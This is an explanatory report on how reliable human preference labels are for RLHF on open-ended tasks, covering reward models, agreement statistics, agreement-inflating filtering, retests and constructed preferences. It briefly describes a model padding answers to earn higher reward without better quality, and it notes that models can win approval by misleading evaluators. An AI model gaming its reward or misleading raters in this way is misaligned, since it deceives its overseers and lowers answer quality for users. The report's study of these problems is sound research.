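# How reliable human raters are when their preferences train AI on open-ended tasks

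## How human judgements become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's opinions of their answers. A developer pays raters, also called annotators, labelers or evaluators, to compare or score answers that a model has written. Each choice or score they record is a preference label. The developer then fits a second model, called a reward model, to predict these labels, and trains the first model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

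Developers rely most on human judgements when they have no other way to tell a good answer from a bad one, as with advice, essays, research reports or replies to someone in distress. A program can check a sum or run code against tests, but these open-ended tasks have no set of correct answers to check against, so the rater's judgement serves as the standard.

### One comparison, from prompt to trained model

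Suppose a person asks a chatbot whether to use a spare £5,000 to pay down a loan or keep it as savings. The model writes two answers. Answer A has six paragraphs with headings and covers interest rates, emergency funds, pensions and budgeting apps. Answer B has three sentences: keep a few months' expenses in cash, compare the loan's interest rate with what a savings account pays, and put the rest wherever the rate is higher.

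A rater reads both answers, A and B, with written instructions about what to reward. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy as examples of the criteria its human reviewers apply. The rater then marks a point on a scale. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work that forces the rater to favour one answer. Before training, developers commonly reduce the mark to "A chosen, B rejected", so a strong preference for A and a slight one leave the same record. The record is also only relative, and an answer can be chosen even when both are wrong.

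The reward model comes next. It takes a prompt and one answer and outputs a single number, r. The usual link between these numbers and the raters' choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the reward model gives answer A a score of 1.8 and answer B a score of 0.6, the gap is 1.2. Since exp(−1.2) is about 0.30, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is 1/1.30, or 77%. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice, which is 0.26 if the rater picked A and 1.46 if the rater picked B. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the total penalty over many thousands of pairs. Only the gap between scores matters, so scores of 101.8 and 100.6 would give the same 77%.

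In the last stage, the original model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. No person reads most of these answers. If the raters favoured headings and the reward model learned that preference, it now influences every answer the model trains on. Developers often repeat the process with comparisons of the newer model's answers, because labels seem to work better when they come from a closely related model's output. Lambert cites 14 stages of data collection for Meta's Llama 2 model.

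### What the formula takes for granted

The formula ranks all answers to a prompt on a single scale, so it cannot represent a rater who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, since r(A) would have to be larger than itself. In the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert traces the idea of a single scale to a 1947 theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which says that one utility function can represent a person's preferences if they obey a few axioms. Lambert argues that essentially none of the axioms hold in RLHF. Preferences drift while people are labelling, change with the framing of the question, and cover tone, honesty, length and much else that the reward model reduces to one number.

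Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, set out three assumptions behind using human judgements as a training signal: the rater has a preference, the task captures it, and combining many raters' answers recovers the true signal. They accept these as a fair approximation when one answer is plainly better than the other. They worry about ambiguous or value-laden comparisons, where people may make up a view on the spot or answer without having one.

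In their example, a rater picks A over B in 75% of contexts, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts to a score gap of 1.1 (the natural logarithm of 3). That gap is sensible to learn if the rater mildly prefers A. But the rater might instead be reacting to which answer came first on the screen, and the formula would still treat A as 1.1 points better.

### Why developers still ask people

In his lecture, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one from Claude and one from ChatGPT, and asks which is better. A developer can write a program to check whether every sentence in such a poem starts with the letter g, but no one has a program that checks whether the poem is good. For the same reason, no one can write the mathematical objective that a training algorithm would need, so developers use human comparisons instead.

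The usual justification is that judging is easier than writing, so a person who could not write either goldfish poem can still pick the better one. This is an empirical claim, and it is unclear how widely it holds. It seems safe for the poems. But if a long research report has a wrong figure on page 30, finding the error may take nearly as much skill and time as writing the page, and a rater with limited time may not look for it.

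Ghafouri and colleagues argue that human preference labels remain central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation, and that human judgement still decides what counts as acceptable or helpful. They accept that the reliability of human raters may matter less now that developers train heavily on tasks with checkable answers and on labels that AI models produce. According to Lambert, the balance of human and AI preference data behind the latest models is not publicly known.

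### Three quantities that can come apart

Much of the dispute about raters is easier to follow if we separate three quantities. The first is what the developer or user truly wants, meaning the verdict they would reach with enough time, expertise and checking. People may want different things, so there may be more than one such verdict. The second is what raters approve under their actual working conditions. The third is what the reward model predicts raters will approve, which is the only one of the three that the training algorithm receives.

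In the loan example, answer A might quote an interest rate that is two years out of date. Someone who checked the rate would give the answer 4 out of 10. The rater doesn't check, likes the thoroughness, and would give it 7. The reward model, trained on ratings from many people who reward figures and headings, predicts 8. The total error is 4 points, of which 3 come from the rater and 1 from the reward model. More labels from similar raters would help reduce the reward model's error but not the raters' own, which they might entrench.

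Developers commonly grade reward models by how often they correctly predict human choices. This accuracy, which Lambert calls "a proxy for a proxy", measures only how well the model predicts what people approve of.

### Reliability, validity and robustness

Reliability is whether labels repeat when another rater judges the same pair or the same rater judges it again later. Validity is whether labels measure what they are meant to measure, which even perfectly reliable labels may not do at all.

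Suppose ten raters compare the same 100 pairs of answers and always pick the longer one. Any two raters agree on every pair, so raw agreement is 100%, and kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, is at its maximum of 1. The raters make the same choices a month later, so test-retest agreement is also 100%. But if the longer answer is better in exactly 50 of the pairs, the labels are right half the time, which is no better than chance. A reward model could learn the raters' rule and predict their choices on new pairs almost perfectly, and no routine check on the data would reveal the problem.

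If raters each pick the better answer 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, two of them agree on only 58% of pairs (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Yet a majority vote among eleven finds the better answer about 92% of the time, because independent mistakes tend to cancel. Adding more raters does not correct a bias they all share. High agreement is therefore weak evidence of good labels until one knows what the raters are agreeing about.

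Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Because each rater can apply their own definition consistently, repeating the question will not reveal the difference. To find it, researchers have to compare response patterns across groups or interview raters about what they took the word to mean.

Labels are robust if they stay valid once a model is trained to earn favorable ones. Suppose the raters who prefer longer answers judge an untrained model, and the longer answer is better in 80 pairs out of 100 because the model's short answers tend to leave things out. A validity test at this point would report 80% accuracy. During training, the model learns that extra paragraphs raise its score whether or not they add anything, so it pads every answer. Length is no longer a good guide to quality, and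 although the raters have not changed, their labels may again be little more accurate than a coin flip. A validity figure from before training can therefore be correct and still fail to describe the labels afterwards.

### What developers publish about their preference data

As of 2026, developers have made public very little of their human preference data or how they collect it. Lambert knows of no open model whose developer has released fully open human preference data together with the methods used to collect it. The largest recent releases are the HelpSteer datasets from the chipmaker NVIDIA. Some of the secrecy comes from contracts, because developers often buy labels from specialist vendors whose default terms often forbid the buyer to release them. A small contract costs about $500,000 and might run for six weeks. Developers also rarely publish their instructions to raters. OpenAI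 published its instructions for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022, but the document later disappeared, and Lambert recovered a copy.

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 disclosure items in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Twelve items concern how a company acquires its data, and the average score on these was 31%. IBM earned every point, Anthropic a quarter of them, OpenAI one and xAI none. Three of the twelve cover data that people create for training: where it comes from, what instructions the workers get, and how and where they work. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, the company's entry in the index for its o3 model, lists all three as "Not disclosed", but its *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes a statement that some of Claude 4's training data came from data-labelling services and paid contractors. None of the 100 items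 covers how often raters agree, so even IBM's full score on data acquisition does not show how often its raters agree.

Disclosure laws have done little to change this. Since January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 3111* has required developers to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* mentions raters, if at all, only in a phrase about information from "human trainers and researchers". Anthropic's version does list human preference data as one of four types of data, as Johnston noted in *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?* Johnston found the document vague but possibly still the best among its peers. The law firm Goodwin (2026) observed that neither company identifies a specific dataset.

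European filings are similar. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) has two sentences on data that the company and its vendors create, and mentions neither preference labels nor raters. Google's summary for Gemma 4 mentions human-preference data in one sentence, without detail. Developers may well have excellent internal figures on their raters, but outsiders cannot check those figures or whether the finished model reflects the instructions the raters received.

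### What different kinds of study can show

Most of the usable evidence therefore comes from public datasets and researchers' own experiments. Each type of study covers only some of the steps between what people want and what the trained model does. The hardest thing to study is whether ratings are valid on open-ended tasks, because that requires an independent standard, and developers hired raters because they didn't have one.

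| Kind of study | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Several raters judge the same answers | How much a label depends on who gives it | Whether the shared view is right |
| The same rater judges twice | How much a label depends on the occasion, the wording or the order | Whether a steady rater is steadily wrong |
| Analysis of disagreements | Whether conflict comes from slips, vague instructions or different values | Whose values to train on |
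| Trials of rater training, screening, question format or pay | Whether a change in procedure causes better or more uniform labels | Whether the gain carries over to other tasks |
| Tests against known answers | Raters' error rate, directly | How they do where no answer is known |
| Stated values set against actual choices | Whether choices reward things that raters say they do not value | Which of the two is closer to what is truly wanted |
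| Theory and training on deliberately faulty labels | How much damage a given kind of error does to a model | Whether real errors look like that |
| Training a model to win approval | Whether approval can rise while quality does not, for instance because the model misleads its evaluators | How often this happens in commercial training |
| Reports from working systems | That a failure reached real users | The cause, when several things changed at once |

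## Studies in which several raters judge the same answers

The simplest test of raters is to show several of them the same two answers and count how often they choose the same one. This needs no answer key, so many papers that collect preference labels report an agreement figure. But papers differ in how they calculate it and in how hard the pairs are, and some first discard the labels that disagreed, so raters of similar quality can produce figures as far apart as 0.43 and 0.89.

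### Four measures of agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. With three raters per item, researchers usually average over the three possible pairs of raters, so an item with two votes for A and one for B counts as one agreement out of three.

This measure flatters raters when one label is much more common than the others. Suppose two raters each check 100 answers for dangerous advice and, without reading them, flag 10 at random. On average they both pass 81 answers and both flag one, so they agree on 82%. Kappa corrects for this:

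kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each rater uses each label. Here, both raters use one label 90% of the time and the other 10%, so chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Kappa is 0 because the raters agree exactly as often as chance predicts. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters, and Fleiss' kappa measures it across a panel.

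If the two answers appear in random order and raters cannot declare a tie, about half of all choices will be A. Chance agreement is then 50%, and kappa is twice the raw agreement, minus one. When one label dominates, the same raw agreement gives a much lower kappa. Two raters who agree on 71.4% of items have a kappa of 0.43 if each chooses A half the time, but only 0.11 if each chooses it 80% of the time. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a study of how language researchers report their use of human annotators, notes that chance-corrected coefficients for its own categories can even turn negative when a label is rare. A low kappa can therefore mean poor raters or just lopsided labels, so it helps to see the raw agreement too.

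Ordinary kappa treats all disagreements alike, even though scores of 3 and 4 are closer than scores of 0 and 4. Quadratic-weighted kappa instead weights each disagreement by the square of the gap. It equals one minus the average squared gap between two raters' scores for the same answer, divided by the average squared gap if their scores were paired at random. Suppose one rater gives five answers the scores 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another gives them 1, 0, 2, 4 and 3. They match on one answer in five, which is the rate expected by chance, so ordinary kappa is 0. But the average squared gap is 0.8, against 4 for random pairing, so weighted kappa is 0.8. Both values are correct, but they measure agreement differently, so one paper's weighted kappa shouldn't be compared with another's ordinary kappa.

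Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can be used with any number of raters, with missing labels, and with ordered or unordered categories. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), for example, uses alpha instead of Cohen's kappa where three annotators rather than two labelled the text. For large sets of two-way choices with no missing labels, alpha and Fleiss' kappa are almost identical.

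### How often raters agree on open-ended work

Some of the best recent evidence on long answers comes from *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, for which Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports. Both reports in a pair answered the same question. Three experts judged each pair, from a group of sixteen who all had at least a master's degree. Each expert chose the report they preferred overall, considering its usefulness, coherence, completeness and fit with what the question asked for.

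Two experts agreed on 71.4% of pairs, or about five in seven, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.428. Agreement of 71.4% gives exactly this kappa if labels were balanced, since (0.714 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.428. Lv and colleagues call this "moderate" agreement, following a verbal scale from 1977.

Agreement was highest on law and regulation (0.503) and on science and technology (0.476), and lowest on daily life (0.371) and the arts (0.348). The authors attribute this to some domains being more verifiable than others. The difference is modest. With balanced labels, these scores mean that the experts disagreed on about a quarter of the pairs even on legal questions, and on about a third in the arts.

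These pairs were deliberately hard to judge. Before the experts saw the reports, reviewers and an AI checker removed those with evident factual errors, disorganised citations or shallow reasoning, and kept the two best for each question. The experts would presumably agree more often if one report in each pair were plainly bad.

OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, *GDPval* (2025), reports a similar level of agreement, calculated differently. Experienced professionals compared a model's deliverable, such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck, with a human professional's. On the benchmark's open set of 220 tasks, the human's version took nearly seven hours to produce on average, and a first grading took almost two. Graders recorded 1 if they preferred the model's work, 0 if they preferred the human's and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement, defined as one minus the gap between two graders' scores, averaged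 70.8%.

A tie set against a clear preference counts here as half an agreement, so the figure is not the usual raw agreement. Graders who picked among the three options at random would score about 56%, not 50%. The paper reports no kappa, reasoning that the usual coefficients suit ordered scores less well, although weighted kappa and alpha can both handle them. Other experts also re-rated cases in which GPT-5's work had lost to the human's, and 23% of these second ratings preferred the model's version.

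In *GDPval*, raters agreed most often when judging the weakest models, because those models' work was easiest to tell from a professional's. Agreement among a developer's raters can therefore fall as its models improve, even if the raters work as carefully as before.

Older datasets show a similar level of agreement, with some oddities. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues asked paid labelers to pick the best of four texts, and found that they themselves agreed with one another far more than the labelers did. OpenAI chose its InstructGPT labelers with a screening test that partly selected for agreement with the researchers, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out. Yet the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), reports higher agreement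 among a second group of labelers who took no test. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) compares crowdworkers with researchers, not with one another. That comparison uses about 320 examples, which the researchers suspected were a poor sample.

In two later datasets, agreement depended on what the raters were judging. The crowdworkers in *Safe RLHF* (2023) agreed more when they judged helpfulness and safety separately than when they gave one overall verdict. The student raters in *RMB* (2024) agreed much more about harm than about helpfulness.

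| Task and raters | Raw agreement | Kappa, if labels were balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Best of four summaries, paid labelers, 2019 | 46% (chance is 25%) | 0.28 |
| Best of four summaries, the researchers, 2019 | 61% (chance is 25%) | 0.48 |
| InstructGPT answers, screened labelers, 2022 | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| InstructGPT answers, unscreened labelers, 2022 | 77.3% | 0.55 |
| Chat answers, Anthropic researchers against crowdworkers, 2022 | about 63% | 0.26 |
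| *Safe RLHF*, one overall verdict | 61.7% | 0.23 |
| *Safe RLHF*, helpfulness alone | 69.0% | 0.38 |
| *Safe RLHF*, safety alone | 66.5% | 0.33 |
| *RMB*, helpfulness | 70% | 0.40 |
| *RMB*, harmlessness | 86% | 0.72 |
| Research reports, experts, 2026 | 71.4% | 0.43 |

Most of the two-way figures for overall quality or helpfulness are between 60% and 80%. Any trend in them would be hard to interpret because the answers, the raters and the difficulty of the pairs all changed at once.

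Agreement can also vary widely between qualities rated on the same answers. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated 60 emotional-support replies on three qualities. Their kappa was 0.80 for "Soothe", 0.69 for "Reframe" and 0.40 for "Endorse". The 95% interval for "Endorse" runs from 0.04 to 0.64, so 60 replies are too few to tell whether agreement on that quality is substantial or barely above chance.

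### Does disagreement between raters limit a model's accuracy?

Lv and colleagues used their labels to train a model that writes scoring criteria for each question. On pairs kept out of training, the criteria ranked the experts' preferred report first 65.68% of the time. They treat the 71.4% agreement among the experts as a practical upper bound for any model trained on these labels, and conclude that most of the remaining error comes from ambiguous pairs rather than a limit on what the model can learn.

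The argument compares how often one expert matches another (71.4%) with how often the model matches the majority vote of three experts. The majority vote may be much more consistent than one expert's judgment, but how consistent it is depends on how the disagreement is distributed across the answers.

Suppose first that the disagreement is spread evenly, so that every pair has a favoured report and each expert independently picks it with the same probability p. Two experts agree if both pick it or neither does, so p² + (1 − p)² = 0.714, which gives p = 0.827. A perfect predictor, which always picks the favoured report, then matches a single expert 83% of the time. It matches the majority of three experts 92% of the time, because the probability that at least two of them pick the favoured report is p³ + 3p²(1 − p). The ceiling in this case is about 20 points higher than the authors suggest.

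If the experts choose as if by coin flip on some pairs and are unanimous on the rest, two experts will agree on half of the random pairs, so 57.2% of all pairs must be random to produce 28.6% disagreement. A perfect predictor would be right on the other 42.8% and on half of the random pairs, for a total of 71.4%. Taking the majority of three votes wouldn't raise this figure, because the majority of three coin flips is also random.

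The true ceiling is probably somewhere in between. If 30% of pairs were coin flips and the experts leaned equally strongly on all the others, the ceiling would be about 83%. As long as the experts judge independently and any of them might see any pair, every mix of close and clear pairs that produces 71.4% agreement gives a ceiling between 71% and 92%. Lv and colleagues have in effect used the lowest ceiling their data allow.

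Their data cannot show which case is closer to the truth. They report that all three experts agreed on 57.8% of pairs, but this figure does not help distinguish the cases. A three-way vote can only split 3–0 or 2–1, so the unanimity rate follows from the pairwise agreement and should be about 57.1% in either extreme case.

Having five experts judge each pair of answers would show whether disagreement is spread evenly across pairs or concentrated in pairs where experts choose at random. About 20% of pairs would split 3–2 in the first case and about 36% in the second, so a few hundred pairs would be enough to tell. Asking the same experts again later would also help, since people seldom repeat random choices reliably.

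A fourth expert would match the majority of the first three on between 71% and 78% of pairs. The model's 65.68% is about 5 to 12 points below that, and between 6 and 26 points below a perfect predictor. The agreement figure does not establish the claim that ambiguity explains most of the remaining error, though the claim could be right.

In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners marked the same 15 Thai bar-exam essay answers, and their average weighted kappa was 0.47. Alpha was 0.73 when three contested answers to one question were excluded, and 0.76 when one examiner was excluded instead. Much of the disagreement may therefore have come from those answers, that examiner or both.

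In other studies, models have passed supposed human ceilings of this kind when scored against a combined label. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, two people gave the same label 79.2% of the time, and the best model scored 79.9% against the combined label. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched 74.8% of individual people's labels from before disagreements were settled. *What Users Cannot See* warns that a model has not necessarily outperformed two experts just because it agrees with their average more than they agree with each other.

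Training can also average out individual raters' quirks. In Anthropic's 2022 data, the largest reward model was trained on crowdworkers' labels but agreed with the researchers slightly more than the crowdworkers did. This would be unexpected if agreement between individuals set a ceiling on the model's agreement with them.

### Why averages are steadier than single labels

In 1910 Charles Spearman and William Brown independently published a formula for how much reliability improves when several measurements are averaged. If r is the correlation between two raters' labels, the reliability of an average over k raters is

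r(k) = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If each label is a signal that all raters share plus the rater's own noise, and its total variance is 1, the signal accounts for r of that variance and the noise for 1 − r. Averaging k raters leaves the signal variance unchanged and divides the noise variance by k. The signal's share of the total is then r / (r + (1 − r)/k), which is the same formula.

For balanced two-way choices, kappa equals the correlation between two raters, so the research-report experts have an r of about 0.43. Averaging the ratings of three experts cuts the noise from 0.57 to 0.19 and raises reliability to 0.43/0.62, or 0.69. Five experts raise it to 0.79, with each added expert helping less than the one before.

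A reliability of 0.69 measures how closely the average votes of two separate three-expert panels would correlate. The second panel would reach the same majority decision as the first on only 71% to 85% of pairs, again depending on how the disagreement is distributed across pairs.

*Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025), a guide for psychologists who collect ratings of words, recommends starting with 12 raters and adding more if the reliability of their average rating is below 0.8. According to the formula, research reports would need six experts per pair to reach 0.8, twice as many as most of these pairs had.

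The formula can also estimate the reliability of a single rater from that of a panel's average. For *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues paid 46 contractors to grade how relevant documents were to a search, with at least three grading each document. The average grades had a rank correlation of 0.773 with those of a second, independent panel. If both panels had three graders per document, the formula implies a correlation of only about 0.53 between two single graders. Similarly, *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) reports reliabilities of 0.49 to 0.55 for individual human ratings, but acceptable reliability for the averages.

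The more labels an average combines, the less it shows about any one of them. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied where people prefer to see an advertisement in a chatbot's answer. They placed the same advertisement before, early in, late in or after the answer in 258 conversations. Twelve students and researchers compared the versions two at a time and answered six questions about each comparison, once with the advertisement marked as sponsored and once without.

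To measure reliability, Ai and colleagues split the conversations into two random halves and estimated the popularity of the four positions in each. They correlated the two sets of four scores, applied the Spearman–Brown correction because each set used half the data, and repeated this for 100 random splits. For overall preference, reliability was 0.975 with the sponsored mark and 0.966 without it.

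This is strong evidence about average taste. Almost any half of the data will show that people disliked advertisements at the top of an answer. But the data cannot show whether two people would choose the same version of a given answer, because no second rater judged the same comparison on the same question. The dataset has 18,576 labels, which is exactly one per question for six comparisons in each of 258 conversations, with six questions and two conditions.

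The individual labels look far less orderly. Ai and colleagues trained models to predict them across all six questions, with A, B and a tie as the options. The best model was right 50.5% of the time with the sponsored mark and 55.8% without it. Some of the error may come from the model rather than the labels. Even if single labels are unreliable, though, the Spearman–Brown formula shows that their average can be highly reliable. Each position appears in 774 of the overall-preference labels in each condition. As a rough guide, an average of 774 labels has a reliability of 0.976 even if that of a single label is only 0.05.

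A company deciding where to put its advertisements could rely on these averages. Training a reward model is harder because the model has to learn which of two particular answers is better, often from one to three labels per pair. Its developers need to know how reliable a single label is, which a split-half reliability of 0.97 does not measure.

The formula also treats every difference between raters as noise. If the raters want different things, adding raters will make the average more stable, but it may be a compromise that few of them would choose.

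### How filtering raises agreement

Developers can also raise agreement by discarding conflicting labels. NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets show how much difference this can make. For the second dataset, *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had about 1,000 people in the United States score answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other qualities. Three people scored each answer, and two more scored it if the first three helpfulness scores differed by more than two points.

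The quadratic-weighted kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after a set of improvements, and to 0.791 after a final filter. In total, the authors and their vendor dropped about half of all annotations.

Some of the changes may have made the raters better. The team clarified its guidelines on awkward cases, such as how to score helpfulness when the prompt is unclear, and at least two people reviewed every annotation. Other steps raised agreement by removing raters and scores that disagreed. The vendor dropped raters who often disagreed with the rest, and the team kept only the three closest of up to five scores for each answer. Finally, it removed the roughly 10% of samples whose remaining scores were still more than two points apart. The guideline changes and the deletions both came between the first figure and the second, so the published numbers don't show how much the raters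 themselves improved.

Keeping only the three most similar labels out of five can make random labels look perfectly reliable. Suppose five raters choose between A and B by flipping coins. One answer always gets at least three votes, so keeping three matching votes and dropping the other two makes every pair in the dataset unanimous. Raw agreement rises from 50% to 100% and kappa from 0 to 1, but the labels still contain no information.

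Calling in extra raters only after a disagreement, as HelpSteer2 did, does not remove the problem. If raters choose between two options by coin flip, the first three agree a quarter of the time. Otherwise two more raters join, and at least three of the five votes are guaranteed to match. If only three matching votes are kept, the dataset again shows perfect agreement, this time after discarding only a third of the labels.

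The same procedure can produce good labels when raters have some ability to identify the better answer. If each rater independently picks it 83% of the time, the three matching votes out of five are for that answer 96% of the time, because they are the majority. But agreement after filtering is 100% whether the labels are 96% accurate or worthless, so only the agreement before filtering can distinguish the two cases.

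Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected three to five labels on each of more than 40,000 pairs of answers for *HelpSteer3-Preference*. Raters used a six-step scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. The researchers kept the three closest labels for each pair and dropped any pair on which those three were more than two points apart. They report a weighted kappa of 0.890, which they attribute to strict recruitment and quality control as well as the filtering.

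The coin-flip proof covers only two options, but a similar argument applies to this scale. At least three of any five labels must favour the same answer, and labels that favour the same answer are at most two points apart, so a pair with five labels always passes the filter, even if the labels are random. If five people labelled every pair by rolling a die, the three closest labels would have a weighted kappa of about 0.88. With only three random labels per pair, the filter would drop 72% of the pairs, but the remaining pairs would still have a weighted kappa of 0.83.

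HelpSteer3's labels are still better than random. Reward models trained on them scored 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, two standard tests of such models, about ten points better than earlier reward models. Random labels could not have produced that improvement. But the 0.890 agreement score is almost no evidence of the labels' quality, because random ratings would have scored nearly as high.

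The filter also keeps pairs on which the raters chose opposite answers. If one rater gives −1 and another gives 1, their scores are only two points apart, so the pair stays in the dataset and weighted kappa counts it as a mild disagreement. Wang and colleagues average the three labels, round the result, and exclude pairs that round to zero from reward-model training.

HelpSteer2's starting kappas, 0.465 for helpfulness and only 0.169 for coherence, are the better guide to how far the raters in these projects agreed. The coherence figure may understate their agreement. Nearly all the answers were coherent, with an average score of 3.6 out of 4 in the finished dataset, and when scores bunch together like this, small differences of opinion are enough to lower kappa.

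## Studies in which the same rater judges twice

Two raters may choose different answers because they want different things, or because one of them might have chosen differently on another day. Asking the same rater to judge the same answers again helps separate these explanations. The rater's tastes are much the same both times, so a changed choice suggests a less lasting cause, such as inattention, noticing a different feature of the answer, or having no real preference.

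Suppose half of a developer's raters like short answers and pick the shorter of two 90% of the time, while the other half pick the longer one 90% of the time. Two raters drawn at random agree on 50% of pairs, as they would if everyone flipped coins. But each rater repeats their own choice 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), compared with 50% for a coin-flipper. The 32-point gap between agreement with oneself and agreement with others comes from lasting differences between people. If a rater's choices on separate occasions are independent, this gap equals twice the variance, across raters, of the probability of picking a given answer. Raters therefore can't, on average, agree with one another more often than with themselves. But if raters remember their first choice, they may repeat it, which breaks the independence, so a retest that comes too soon overstates how stable they are.

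Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* that annotators agreed with themselves more than with one another. Eight annotators used a five-point scale to score how similar two AI-written answers were. Different annotators agreed only modestly, with an alpha between 0.33 and 0.61. When the same annotator saw a pair again in reverse order, the two scores never differed by more than one point. This is a loose test, because two random scores would be that close 52% of the time. The annotators were also judging similarity, which isn't the same as stating a preference.

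People don't always repeat their own judgments, even when they choose from a fixed list. In *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (2024), one annotator sorted news articles by topic twice, under the same instructions and with the earlier labels hidden. The agreement between the two rounds, measured by alpha, was about 0.80. OpenAI's GPT-4o reached 0.93 on the same test.

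Ghafouri and colleagues point out in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* that preference datasets typically lack repeated items of this kind.

### A retest after three days

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like chatbot answers that draw on stored information about them, includes one of the few direct retests of preference labels. Participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, one written with access to their personal details and one without. Ten of them returned three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs again, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer in 51 cases, or 68%.

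This should have been a fairly easy test, because the participants were judging answers to their own questions and didn't have to guess what a stranger wanted. The researchers had also used an AI evaluator to pick, from 100 candidate pairs per person, the 15 in which the stored information made the largest difference between the answers.

The earlier formula for agreement between two experts, p² + (1 − p)², also applies when one rater judges the same comparison twice. It gives 0.68 when p, the probability of picking the favoured answer, is 0.8 (0.64 + 0.04). A rater who repeats 68% of their choices may therefore be picking their favoured answer 80% of the time. With only 75 comparisons, the margin of error on the 68% is about 10 points either way, and probably more because the comparisons come from just ten people. A repeat rate between 57% and 79% corresponds to a p between 0.69 and 0.88.

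The calculation assumes two options, but participants could also answer "about the same", a tie. In all 75 comparisons they first preferred one option, and the study counted a later tie as a mismatch. The published table does not show how many of the 24 mismatches were ties and how many were reversals. If 8 were ties, the remaining 67 comparisons would match 76% of the time and p would be about 86%.

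Participants who had first called an answer "much better" preferred it again in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%), compared with 17 of 29 (58.6%) for "slightly better". The researchers took this as a reason to keep only the strong preferences, which left 291 pairs for their reward model. The difference of 15 percentage points has a margin of error of about 22 points, so this retest can't establish that slight preferences are less stable, though that is plausible.

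### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

The calculation above assumes that the instability is the same on every pair, but it could be concentrated in some pairs, as could the experts' disagreements over research reports. Raters would also repeat 68% of their choices if they always did so on 36% of pairs and flipped a coin on the other 64%. The labels on that 64% would then carry no information about what the rater likes, whereas every label carries some if the instability is evenly spread. Here too, it would take about five rounds of labels to begin to tell the two cases apart.

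The difference also affects how to judge the study's reward model, which predicted 72.8% of the strong preferences correctly. Raters repeated 73.9% of such preferences on retest. At that rate, a perfect predictor would score about 85% if every comparison were equally unstable, but only 74% if raters chose at random on some comparisons and always gave the same answer on the rest. The model's score may therefore be close to the best possible or well below it.

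Social scientists have studied both kinds of instability for decades. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that, for many people and many policy issues, the correlation between answers to the same question at different times was close to zero. Converse called these answers non-attitudes because people without an opinion had given one anyway. Later researchers suggested that people do this to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Such answers don't predict behaviour or fit with a person's related views, and survey results can change dramatically when the survey offers a "don't know" option.

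The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference while answering, using whatever considerations seem relevant, instead of recalling one they already hold. Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed in 1971 that people may choose one bet over another yet put a higher price on the one they rejected. Similarly, a rater might prefer answer A in a direct comparison but give answer B the higher score. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that "90% survival" and "10% mortality" lead to different choices although they mean the same thing. The political scientist John Zaller argued in 1992 that people hold a mixture of considerations about an issue and answer from whichever ones are on their mind.

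Ghafouri and colleagues apply this research to AI raters and sort labels into four categories.

| Category | What produced the label | What they would do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference but the task demands an answer | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | Ask the question more carefully |
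| Measurement artifact | The rater misreads the answer, the task or the scale | Fix the task or screen the rater |
| Genuine preference | The rater has a real attitude, though perhaps not a fully settled one | Train on it |

In the paper's scheme, a rater who changes their score for the same item probably has a non-attitude, and one whose answer changes with the wording probably has a constructed preference. The paper acknowledges that these categories can be hard to separate. A weak preference and no preference at all may produce the same pattern of answers.

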